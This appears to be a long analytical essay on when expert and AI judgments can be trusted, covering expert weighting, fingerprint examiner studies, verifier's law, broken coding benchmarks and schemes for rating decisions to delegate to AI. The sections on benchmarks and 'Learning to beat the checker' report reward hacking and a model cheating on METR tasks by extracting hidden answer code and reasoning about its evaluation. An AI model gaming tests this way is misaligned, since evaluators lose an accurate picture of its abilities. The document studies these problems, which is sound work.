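The obvious alternative to Cooke's weights is to weight every expert equally. Cooke's weights nearly always do better on the seed questions, but the analyst used the answers to those questions to set the weights, so the comparison is biased in their favour. In 2008 Robert Clemen questioned whether they also do better on questions that weren't used to set them.

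In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke compared Cooke's weights with equal weights in 33 studies carried out since 2006. They set the weights using about 80% of the seed questions in each study, scored the combined forecast on the rest, and repeated this for every way of splitting the questions. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on the held-out questions, and in 32 when they scored the forecasts on the same questions they had used to set the weights. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of 26 or more wins would be less than 1 in 1,000.

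This is good evidence that performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others. But the advantage came from narrower ranges, and Cooke's weights lost some calibration on the questions held back. Colson and Cooke also measured success by the product of calibration and information, the same quantity the weights reward, so someone who cared mainly about avoiding surprises might prefer the simple average.

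An expert's score on seed questions is much weaker evidence about the real questions than about other seed questions. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that researchers can rarely check answers to the real questions, since they usually ask experts because nobody can find out the answer. Seed questions about last year's leakage may reward people who remember the records, while for the real question they must imagine a flood that has never happened. An auditor who is good at judging customers' debts and poor at spotting fraud would get a misleadingly high weight if all the seed questions were about debts.

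### Consistency and reputation

Psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau, who had compiled the lists of good and bad professions, proposed a test that needs no right answers at all. They built on an idea of the statistician William Cochran, so it is called the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index. An expert should give different answers to different cases and the same answer when the same case comes up again. The index divides the variation between cases by the variation within them. If a judge rates each of *n* cases *r* times, *x*ᵢⱼ is the *j*th rating of case *i*, *M*ᵢ is the average rating of case *i*, and *M* is the average of all the ratings, then

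index = [*r* × Σ(*M*ᵢ − *M*)² / (*n* − 1)] / [ΣΣ(*x*ᵢⱼ − *M*ᵢ)² / (*n*(*r* − 1))]

Suppose that two doctors each rate the seriousness of four patients' illnesses from 0 to 100, and see the same files again a month later:

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 20, 24 | 30, 50 |
| Patient 2 | 40, 44 | 45, 35 |
| Patient 3 | 60, 64 | 50, 70 |
| Patient 4 | 80, 84 | 65, 55 |
| Index | 167 | 2.1 |

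Doctor B's ratings of one patient vary almost as much as her ratings of different patients, so they can't be a reliable guide to how ill anyone is. Doctor A passes easily, but she would also pass if she rated patients by the alphabetical order of their surnames, just as the astrologer in Larrick and Feiler's example can be consistent about the stars. The index can therefore expose a bad judge, but a good score doesn't establish that a judge is good. The score also depends on which cases are chosen. If all four patients were equally ill, a perfect doctor would give them the same rating and score badly.

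Studies of fingerprint examiners can show how much consistency reveals about accuracy, because researchers know the true source of the prints. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave examiners some of the same pairs of prints again. None repeated a false identification, though there were only four to repeat. But they repeated 30% of their wrong exclusions, and a test of consistency would miss those errors.

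Comparing different examiners has the same weakness. In the 2011 study, examiners wrongly excluded 5.3% of the same-finger pairs they saw. If their errors were independent, two examiners would both exclude the same pair about 0.3% of the time. Ulery and colleagues estimate 0.85%, because some pairs mislead many people. One such pair included a badly distorted print, and 15 of the 18 examiners who saw it excluded it. The other three didn't commit either way, so nobody got it right, and anyone who took the majority view as the truth would have scored those three lower. A second opinion would still have caught most of the wrong exclusions. It would also have caught all six false identifications, because no two examiners falsely identified the same pair.

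Field studies usually identify experts by their colleagues' recognition, which is the easiest test to use where those colleagues can see results. Firefighters can see how far a fire spread under one captain and compare it with similar fires under others. Fingerprint examiners see little more than whether a colleague agrees with them. Certified examiners in the 2011 study reached definite conclusions more often than the others, but weren't significantly more accurate, and at least three of the five people who made false identifications were certified. Bitemark examiners' colleagues vouch for their method too, but PCAST found that the examiners can't even agree consistently on whether an injury is a human bite.

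## Whether the same conditions hold for AI systems and their checkers

Kahneman and Klein set out conditions for trusting people, but their argument is easy to restate for an AI model:

1. A model can become skilled only at tasks that contain regularities.
2. It can learn those regularities only from accurate and plentiful feedback.
3. The confidence it expresses is a poor guide to whether it is right.

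If all three hold, someone who knew how developers had trained a model could predict which of its answers deserve trust.

The first premise has an exception that hardly arises for people. A computer that can check answers with little computation may not need to recognise anything. Suppose a program's guesses at a puzzle are right 1% of the time. If it makes 500 independent guesses and a reliable checker picks out any correct ones, the chance of finding a solution is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives the real example of AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes many solutions to a problem, scores them automatically and builds on the best. One such problem is to find the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 smaller ones. AlphaEvolve doesn't need to be good at hexagon problems in general, because the user wants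 only this one solved.

Generating many answers and checking each one doesn't work when they can't all be tried, as when a fire commander has 500 possible plans for one fire. The method also fails without a checker, since a user can't choose among 500 guesses about next year's share price. For most professional judgments, then, a model has to learn the regularities beforehand, as a person does.

### Where a model's feedback comes from

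A language model first learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. The feedback is immediate, covers every prediction and is always right about what the author wrote. But people write false things, and where a mistake is common enough, repeating it is the best prediction. Text is therefore a kind environment for learning to write as people do, but less so for learning what is true.

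Developers then have people compare answers, and train the model to make the preferred kind more likely. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out that this feedback carries over the raters' disagreements, which it treats as noise in the training signal. If 60% of raters prefer one answer, a rater picked at random has a 40% chance of choosing the other. Asking more raters averages out this noise, but it can't remove an error that most of them share, such as preferring the more fluent answer when they can't check which is correct.

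The third source is automatic scoring, known as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt against an answer key or a set of tests, and training reinforces whatever led to the successes. In his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, credits this training with most of that year's progress in capability. Models stayed about the same size, but developers ran this kind of training for much longer.

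People keep learning at work, while a released model usually doesn't change as a result of its own decisions. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes companies that build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or a spreadsheet before release. A model that then makes the same mistake for a thousand customers will make it for the next one too, unless the developer collects the mistakes and retrains it. So whether a model had a chance to learn depends mostly on its training.

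### The claim that AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check

In 2025 Wei proposed a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He lists five properties that make a task verifiable, and they are close to the conditions for human learning:

| Condition for human learning | Wei's condition for AI |
|---|---|
| Feedback is clear about what was right | Everyone agrees what a good solution is |
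| Feedback is prompt | Checking a solution takes seconds |
| There is plenty of practice | A computer can check many solutions at once |
| Feedback is accurate | The score closely tracks the quality of the solution |
| Feedback shows how far off a judgment was | Solutions can be ranked, as well as marked right or wrong |

Wei's list leaves out regularity, but he brings it in when he predicts that AI will solve every task that is easy to verify and "possible to solve". This wording makes the prediction hard to refute, because anyone can say that an unsolved task was impossible.

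Checking is sometimes much easier than solving, as with a sudoku, and sometimes much harder. Wei gives the example of a new diet of bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose and years to test. Preparation can also make checking easier. Checking a program by reading it is tedious, but once someone has written good tests, a computer can check any number of attempts.

In a post that November, reproduced by MarketNews, Karpathy similarly argued that AI models improve rapidly at verifiable tasks such as mathematics and coding, perhaps surpassing the best experts, but lag at creative and strategic ones. In his view, this explains why their abilities are so uneven.

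### How well the claim stands up

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) that people have proposed, and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. But he also says that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. That leaves almost no hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare with the solved ones, just as the hiring manager never sees how rejected applicants would have done.

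*Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research institute Epoch AI, offers somewhat better evidence. Epoch found that progress on three measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. All three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and Epoch warns that progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up as much. But developers had also targeted these two fields, so ease of checking may explain only part of the speedup.

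*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) offers some evidence against the idea that easy checking drives progress. It examines what determines how soon 60 language model benchmarks stop distinguishing between the best models, and reports that closed-ended formats, such as multiple choice, made little difference. If easy checking drove progress, one might expect models to master those formats first. The test is weak, though, because every benchmark with a leaderboard has some workable way of scoring answers.

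The most direct test is in *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*. METR is a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, and it estimates how long each of its tasks takes a skilled person. A model's record across all the tasks gives an expected success rate for a task of a given length. The post measured how much better or worse than expected four models did on each task, and used a fifth model, GPT-5.4, to rate the tasks on about 25 features, including whether an agent could easily check its own score. The features picked in advance as most promising had small effects with wide margins of error, and one had the opposite effect to the one expected. The only feature with a significant effect, and only barely, was whether known approaches were enough to solve the task.

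The author calls this mostly a null result and suspects that the data are the reason. Every task in METR's set is a software task that a computer can grade, so the set leaves out the tasks on which the law predicts that models will do worst. The result doesn't refute the law, but it suggests that ease of checking doesn't help distinguish between tasks that are all fairly easy to check.

A task can also be hard to verify because the models attempting it are too weak. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a test in which 12 models released over three years tried to reproduce the same piece of research. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade, but partial progress was steady across the series. Anyone who had classified the task from the early attempts would have called it unverifiable. This is only one task, but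 it shows why researchers would have to classify tasks before looking at the results.

Tasks that are hard to check also tend to need new ideas, and most of the evidence can't separate the effects of the two. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats them as separate dimensions, and estimates that people have to put in the least effort when a task is both familiar and easy to check. The evidence supports the direction of Wei's law, but nobody has shown that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the task is to check.

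### Tests that mark correct work wrong

Automatic scoring is fast, cheap and consistent, but it can be consistently wrong. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of AI programming, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model receives a description of the problem and changes the code, and hidden tests decide whether the change works. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping those that seemed fair.

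In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that an earlier model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers looked at each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- **Tests that were too narrow (35.5%)** demanded details that the description didn't mention. In one problem, the tests looked for a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.
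- **Tests that were too wide (18.8%)** checked for extra work. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.
- **Other flaws (5.1%)** didn't fit either group.

OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so flaws are probably rarer in the other 362. Even so, the 82 flawed problems are 16% of the whole set. A perfect programmer who failed all of them would score 84%, and the best model at the time scored 80.9%.

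Some models passed the unfair tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description never mentioned, and the model's reasoning included details about it memorized from the project's release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem descriptions word for word, because the models had been trained on these public projects.

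OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. An automated review had found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers had found 249. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, based on a separate audit of the whole set, reports that 15–24% of the tasks can't be solved as written. The estimates differ partly because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests let incomplete work pass.

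The top score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score only 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests can explain some of these passes, and access to the answers may explain others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

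People can measure a checker's error rate the same way they measure a fingerprint examiner's. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) compares an automatic checker for scientific computing tasks with blinded human reviewers on 100 valid and 100 invalid outputs. The checker accepted two invalid outputs and rejected two valid ones, but with so few cases the true error rates could be as high as 7%.

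When most attempts are wrong, even a 2% error rate can leave many wrong attempts among those a checker accepts. If 50 of 1,000 attempts are correct, this checker would accept 49 of them and 19 of the 950 wrong ones, so 28% of the accepted attempts would be wrong. Many checkers are worse. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) finds that the checkers built into three web-browsing tests wrongly passed more than 20% of failed attempts, as judged by a stronger automatic checker that may itself make mistakes.

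### Learning to beat the checker

A person may learn the wrong lesson from inaccurate feedback, and a model in training is very likely to, because training strengthens whatever scores well. *Veritas* (2026) describes how a flaw in the checker leads training to optimise for the flaw instead of the task, which researchers call reward hacking. It also explains why good checkers are hard to write. For example, company policy may require a customer-service agent to ask for confirmation before issuing a refund and to report it afterwards, but a checker based only on the customer's request would miss those rules.

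Training can quickly turn a rare trick into a model's usual approach. Suppose a model attempts a type of problem honestly 99% of the time and uses a trick the other 1%. The honest approach passes the tests one time in five, and the trick always passes. If each round of training copied the approaches in proportion to how often they passed, the odds of using the trick would grow fivefold each round. The trick's share would rise from 1% to 5%, 20%, 56% and then 86% in four rounds. Real training changes the model less in each round, and honest attempts may improve along the way, but there are many more rounds.

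Cheating also makes it hard to say how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

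| How cheating attempts count | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

Deciding how to count the model's cheating attempts is the same problem as deciding how to count fingerprint examiners' inconclusive answers, but the choice affects the result much more. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have done those tasks honestly, when it might have. Excluding the cheating attempts removes most of the evidence about long tasks. Counting them as successes measures the model's skill at beating tests. METR considers none of the three numbers robust, and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication,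 though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### Passing the tests and failing the expert

Even sound tests may cover only part of what people want. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. The model passed the programmers' tests in 38% of its attempts. The researchers then read 15 of its submissions and judged that none was good enough to add to the project without changes. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do what the task required.

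The researchers thought those four would each take a person about 26 minutes to fix, so the model's work still had some value. The sample is tiny, the projects have unusually high standards, and the model is far behind those of late 2026. But Baker (2026), in *Passing tests are not enough*, reports that METR found the same pattern in March 2026, when many changes that passed the SWE-bench tests still fell short of the software maintainers' standards.

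Research has no set of tests to pass. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and access to computing power. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as if they were conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

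The agents got prompt, usable feedback but did little with it, like the therapists who saw their patients' scores before every session. They repeatedly sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and carrying on in the same direction. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the money unspent.

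The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two papers is also a small sample. A repeat with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results on one of them, but stronger models have appeared since. Kirgis and colleagues chose the original authors as graders because ordinary peer review is so noisy. When a leading AI conference had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Grading by people who know the question takes days per paper, which is why there were only two. When checking takes this long, developers can't use it for millions of training attempts.

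### Thousands of cases, one judge

A model is much easier to test than a person. An adviser who is right 55% of the time and makes ten predictions a year would need 62 years, or about 617 predictions, to prove her skill. A model could answer 617 questions with known answers in an afternoon. Researchers can also give a model the same case again with one detail changed to see whether that detail affects its answer, but a doctor would remember the patient.

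It is easy to find out how a model performs, but asking many copies of it for a second opinion adds little, because they have the same training and so tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of *n* judges have equal variance and correlate at *c*, the variance of their average error is *c* + (1 − *c*)/*n* times that of one judge. With 29 judges, averaging removes 77% of the variance if the correlation is 0.2, but less than 10% if it is 0.9.

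A checker may share fewer errors with the solver when the two are different models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares models that check their own solutions with models that check other models' solutions. Checking by a different model helped more on the kinds of problem that models solve more often, but there was no such relation when a model checked its own work. This fits the idea that a model overlooks its own errors, although the comparison doesn't measure how far errors overlap.

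Test conditions can also differ from conditions of use, just as a manager's new applicants can differ from his past ones. A model may have seen the test questions in training, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, or it may recognise that it is being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its evaluation environment, so its behaviour there may not carry over to ordinary work.

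### Whether models know when they are wrong

The third premise, that confidence is a poor guide, is harder to test for models because a model can express confidence both through the probability it assigns to each possible answer and through how sure its sentences sound. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy well on a multiple-choice exam after the first stage of training, but less well after the later stages. That model is now several generations old, and good calibration on exam questions doesn't guarantee good calibration elsewhere. Physicians, for example, were well calibrated about heart disease in one study and poorly calibrated in another.

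The usual way of scoring tests rewards models for sounding sure. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points, more than the zero for admitting ignorance. A model trained or ranked this way does best by always answering. If a wrong answer lost nine points, a model with a chance *p* of being right would average *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points, so it would gain by answering only if *p* were above 90%.

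*When Does Verification Pay Off?* finds a strong correlation between how often models solve a kind of problem and how accurately they judge solutions to it. Their judgments are therefore also least useful on the problems they often get wrong, where people most need them. Puzzles such as sudoku are partial exceptions because a model can check a solution against simple rules, but it has no such shortcut for checking the product of two large matrices.

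Gans adds that signals of where an AI is reliable lose some of their value once it is good enough to trust everywhere. Until then, better calibration would be valuable, but users can't assume that how confident a model sounds reflects how likely it is to be right.

### Reviewers as learners

People who check an AI's work also need practice and feedback. Suppose a model makes one error in 200 answers, and a reviewer reads 50 answers a day and catches half of the errors. She will catch about one error every eight working days. Nobody tells her about the errors she misses, so she knows only about the ones she caught and may easily conclude that she catches nearly all errors.

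Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, proposes a theory of what people learn from reviewing an AI system's answers, and distinguishes checking an answer from copying it. Suppose an assistant says there isn't enough evidence that a sports drink helps people who don't exercise, because the only trial was in trained athletes. A person who trusts the assistant can agree without reading the evidence. But if she has to say which change to the trial would alter the verdict, she can't copy the answer. She has to recognize that a trial should test the people the claim is about, and she will need that rule for other claims.

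Trattner assumes that people check less as an assistant seems more reliable. If someone hears that it is right a share *ρ* of the time, gives that statement as much weight as *κ* verdicts, and then sees *m* of *n* verdicts turn out right, the reliability she perceives is

(*κρ* + *m*)/(*κ* + *n*)

Suppose a user is told that an assistant's verdicts are right 80% of the time, and she gives that figure as much weight as 20 verdicts she has seen herself. If the next 80 verdicts are all right, her estimate of its accuracy rises to (16 + 80)/100 = 96%. A warning that the assistant makes mistakes therefore wears off if she never sees one.

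An assistant that is always right may teach people less than one that sometimes errs, even if they get a correct explanation after every answer. Trattner calls this the accuracy paradox. The theory predicts that the difference disappears when the task forces people to check the assistant's answers. So far only simulations support these predictions, and Trattner says that simulations don't validate the theory. The theory also covers only practice followed by correct feedback, which many reviewers never get.

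Three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina (2022), which Trattner cites, suggest that the timing of feedback matters. People judged the nutrients in meals. They learned from an AI's explanations when it didn't recommend an answer, and from a correct explanation shown after they had answered. But when they answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation with its explanation, they learned no more than people who were told only whether they were right.

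People also tend to follow bad advice. In an experiment by Shaw and Nave (2026), correct advice from an AI made people about 25 percentage points more accurate, and wrong advice made them about 15 points less accurate. If those effects stayed the same whatever the AI's error rate, an AI that was right 90% of the time would raise average accuracy by 25 × 0.9 − 15 × 0.1 = 21 points. An employer would see a large improvement, even though reviewers did worse than they would have alone when the AI was wrong, which is when they were needed.

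Reliance on AI can also leave people with less skill. The best evidence in Trattner's review comes from randomised experiments. Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that high-school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse than students who had practised without AI when they later took an exam without it. A chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this. Wiles and colleagues (2026) gave management consultants GPT-4 for data-science tasks. The consultants did better while they had it, but afterwards they knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources. This shows that they failed to gain knowledge, which is different from losing existing skill.

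The colonoscopy study comes closer to showing a loss of existing skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for growths with a camera, and AI can point out suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors performed worse without AI after they had worked with it. The study was observational, so other changes, such as a different mix of patients, may account for part of the result. It is also the most worrying of these studies, because the doctors were already experienced at the task.

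People may not notice such changes in themselves. *The Novelty Bottleneck* describes a trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025, and newer ones may well save time. When METR tried to repeat the trial in 2026, the experiment became unreliable because programmers refused to work without AI. A hospital or firm where everyone always uses AI has the same problem, since it has no record of unaided work that would reveal a loss of skill.

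## Rating decisions for AI by these conditions

A manager who wants to hand some decisions over to AI can't study each one at length first. A quicker method would be to rate each type of decision on the conditions for learning and checking a judgment, and start with the types that rate well. The rating below is an illustration. Its scales are arbitrary and nobody has validated it. It applies to narrow types of decision, such as approving a personal loan, because a rating for "banking" would average over tasks with very different conditions.

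### Six measurements

Each type of decision gets between 0 and 4 points on six things:

| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of the best predictor over the base rate (% of squared error removed) | under 2 | 2–10 | 10–25 | 25–50 | over 50 |
| Delay until the outcome | over 10 years | 1–10 years | 1–12 months | 1–30 days | under a day |
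| Scored cases per year | under 10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 | over 10,000 |
| Error rate of the check (% of cases) | over 30 | 15–30 | 5–15 | 1–5 | under 1 |
| Cases whose outcome someone sees (%) | under 10 | 10–50 | 50–80 | 80–95 | over 95 |
| Match (% of real cases that resemble the test cases) | under 10 | 10–50 | 50–80 | 80–95 | over 95 |

The gain measures how much better the best available predictor does than someone who always states the base rate. Tetlock's nuclear specialists, for example, cut the squared error by about half. A check is in error when its result is wrong, as when a correct program fails a badly written test. The share of outcomes seen includes the outcomes of rejected options as well as chosen ones. The match is the hardest to measure, because someone has to decide which test cases are similar enough to a real one.

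The next table applies the scales to six decisions at an imaginary software firm, bank, hospital, employer, laboratory and government. All the figures are assumptions, with the points in brackets:

| Decision | Gain | Delay | Scored cases per year | Check errors | Outcomes seen | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code patch with tests | 40% (3) | 10 minutes (4) | 50,000 (4) | 10% (2) | 100% (4) | 70% (2) |
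| Loan approval | 8% (1) | 2 years (1) | 20,000 (4) | 0.5% (4) | 60% (2) | 85% (3) |
| Sepsis alert | 20% (2) | 2 days (3) | 5,000 (3) | 10% (2) | 70% (2) | 60% (2) |
| Hiring choice | 15% (2) | 9 months (2) | 150 (2) | 20% (1) | 5% (0) | 60% (2) |
| Research direction | 5% (1) | 4 years (1) | 12 (1) | 25% (1) | 30% (1) | 30% (1) |
| Thirty-year policy | unknown (0) | 30 years (0) | 1 (0) | 40% (0) | 5% (0) | 15% (1) |

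The software firm tests every patch, but the tests cover only some of the situations in which customers will use the program. The bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. A sepsis alert warns staff that a patient may be developing a life-threatening reaction to an infection. If they give antibiotics and the patient stays well, they can't tell whether the treatment worked or the alert was false. The employer sees results only from the 150 of 3,000 applicants it hires, the laboratory only from the 12 of 40 directions it pursues, and the government only from the one policy it adopts out of 20. Thirty years later, people will still dispute whether that policy caused what happened.

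### Adding the points or taking the lowest

A rater can combine the six scores into one by adding them, which assumes that a strength in one respect makes up for a weakness in another, or by taking the lowest, which assumes that it never does.

| Decision | Sum (out of 24) | Lowest score (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Code patch with tests | 19 | 2 |
| Loan approval | 15 | 1 |
| Sepsis alert | 14 | 2 |
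| Hiring choice | 9 | 0 |
| Research direction | 6 | 1 |
| Thirty-year policy | 1 | 0 |

The hiring choice ranks fourth by the sum of its scores but ties for last by its lowest score, because the employer learns nothing about 95% of the applicants. The employer can also use the lowest score to decide what to fix. Finding out how 300 rejected applicants did elsewhere would raise the share of outcomes seen to 15% and the lowest score to 1. A one-point improvement on any other condition would raise the sum by the same amount.

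Adding the points can give absurd results. Suppose an AI model picks several thousand shares a year using only public information. Its results arrive within a year, they are exact, and anyone can see the prices of the shares it didn't pick. It would get 0 points for gain, 2 for delay, 3 for cases, 4 for the check, 4 for outcomes seen and perhaps 3 for match. Its total of 16 is higher than the total for loan approval, even though nobody should expect the model to have any skill.

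Taking the lowest score has the opposite problem. It rates loan approval the same as choosing research directions, although Kahneman and Klein describe loans as a case where algorithms brought an unequivocal improvement. The bank waits a long time for outcomes but eventually has thousands of accurate ones. A low gain isn't a reason to keep a loan officer in charge either, because formulas have a clear advantage over people when the cues are weak.

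Whether one measurement can make up for another depends on which two they are. A large number of cases can make up for a check that makes random errors. Suppose a judge is right with probability *a* in yes-or-no cases that a coin would get right half the time, and the check is wrong in a random share *e* of cases. The judge will appear to be right with probability

0.5 + (*a* − 0.5)(1 − 2*e*)

If the check is wrong 25% of the time, someone who is right 60% of the time appears to be right only 55% of the time. Telling her apart from a coin-flipper then takes 617 scored predictions instead of 153. In general, the number needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2*e*)², so the time until anyone can tell whether such a judge has skill is roughly

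delay + 153 / (scored cases per year × (1 − 2*e*)²)

This formula gives about two days for the code patch, three weeks for the sepsis alert, two years for loan approval, three and a half years for hiring, 55 years for research directions and thousands of years for the policy. The true times would be longer where one outcome is rare, as loan defaults are, but the formula combines three of the measurements into a length of time, which is meaningful in a way that a sum of points is not.

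A poor match or unseen outcomes cause systematic errors, which more cases can't correct. The employer could therefore reach a confident verdict after three and a half years and still be wrong. It would make sense to rank decisions by time to a verdict and to treat a very low score for match or outcomes seen as a reason not to trust that verdict.

### When to use an algorithm

Kahneman and Klein's paper contains an older and simpler scheme. They credit the naturalistic school with stressing that an algorithm needs:

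- confidence that the list of variables it will use is adequate
- a reliable and measurable criterion of success
- a body of similar cases
- benefits that justify the cost of building it
- a low chance that changing conditions will make it obsolete.

Kahneman and Klein treat all five conditions as necessary, so failing one is enough to rule an algorithm out. Loan approval meets all five reasonably well. The thirty-year policy has no agreed criterion or body of similar cases, and circumstances will almost certainly change before the result is known. Kahneman and Klein don't require the algorithm to be very accurate. Their list also doesn't address the unseen outcomes of rejected cases, so an employer could satisfy it with records of only the people it hired.

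Language models change the first condition. A loan formula has a fixed list of variables that someone can inspect, while a language model works from whatever text it receives, so the condition now depends on whether that text contains the information relevant to the decision.

### Delegating to AI agents

More recent schemes deal with AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes 11 characteristics of a task that matter when someone delegates it. Verifiability is the closest to the six-part rating. Others include how uncertain the task is, how long it takes, how much success is a matter of taste, how serious a failure would be, and whether anyone can undo the effects.

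Their main proposal about checking is "contract-first decomposition", under which nobody delegates a task until there is a precise way to verify the result. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the system keeps splitting the task until an available check, such as a proof or an automated test, can verify each piece. People can take on some of the pieces.

Splitting a task into checkable pieces works well if the quality of the whole depends only on the quality of the pieces. A pension reform, for example, has checkable pieces, such as the arithmetic of the cost projections and the consistency of the draft law. All of them could be correct and the reform could still leave pensioners worse off in 2056. Splitting the task still helps to identify the judgment that nobody can check, but doesn't make it easier to check.

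### The checker matters as much as the task

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, start from the worker instead of the task. Their worker chooses how much to delegate to AI and how hard to check its output. If she delegates a share *d* of her tasks, her own accuracy is *w*, the AI's accuracy is *a*, and she catches a share *c* of its errors and then redoes those tasks herself, the share of tasks done correctly is

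(1 − *d*)*w* + *da* + *d*(1 − *a*)*cw*

In their illustration, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. If she delegates everything, catches two thirds of the AI's errors and corrects 75% of those, accuracy rises to 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.67 × 0.75, or about 82%. If she catches none, it falls to 65%. She has to catch at least 38% of the errors to match her accuracy working alone. So whether a task is worth delegating to a given AI model can depend on the worker.

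A worker who is poor at checking may delegate anyway, without any bias or misunderstanding. In the illustration, she values a success at 8 and a failure at −6, and subtracts the effort she puts in. Doing the task herself is worth 14 × 0.75 − 6 = 4.5 minus her effort, while delegating without checking is worth 14 × 0.65 − 6 = 3.1. If the task takes 1.3 in effort, she does all of it herself. If it takes 1.5, she delegates all of it, and accuracy drops from 75% to 65%. Her employer ends up worse off because it loses more from failures than she does. Huang and colleagues emphasise that such changes can be abrupt, so gradual trends may give an employer little warning.

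*Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), an interview study, found that whether teachers could verify AI output depended less on the output or its explanation than on whether they had a standard to judge it by. One teacher let AI write whole question papers because he could check each one against the textbook that the examination board would test. Eight of the nine teachers who used AI in lesson planning limited it to formatting the objectives or making suggestions about them. Interviews can't show how many errors the teachers caught, but they suggest that the error rate of a check should come with a description of who is checking.

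### Do raters agree?

A rating is of little use if two people score the same decision very differently. Several groups have tested rater agreement on related schemes, and most used AI models as the raters.

The scheme most like the six-part rating comes from *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026), which measures how feasible it would be to train AI on a task by trial and error with automatic scoring. An AI model scored 17,951 task descriptions from O\*NET, a US database of occupations. Tasks that need a body get zero. The others get 1 to 10 points on each of eight criteria, including how to verify the result, whether a computer can simulate the setting, and how frequent and detailed the feedback is. The index is the average of these scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

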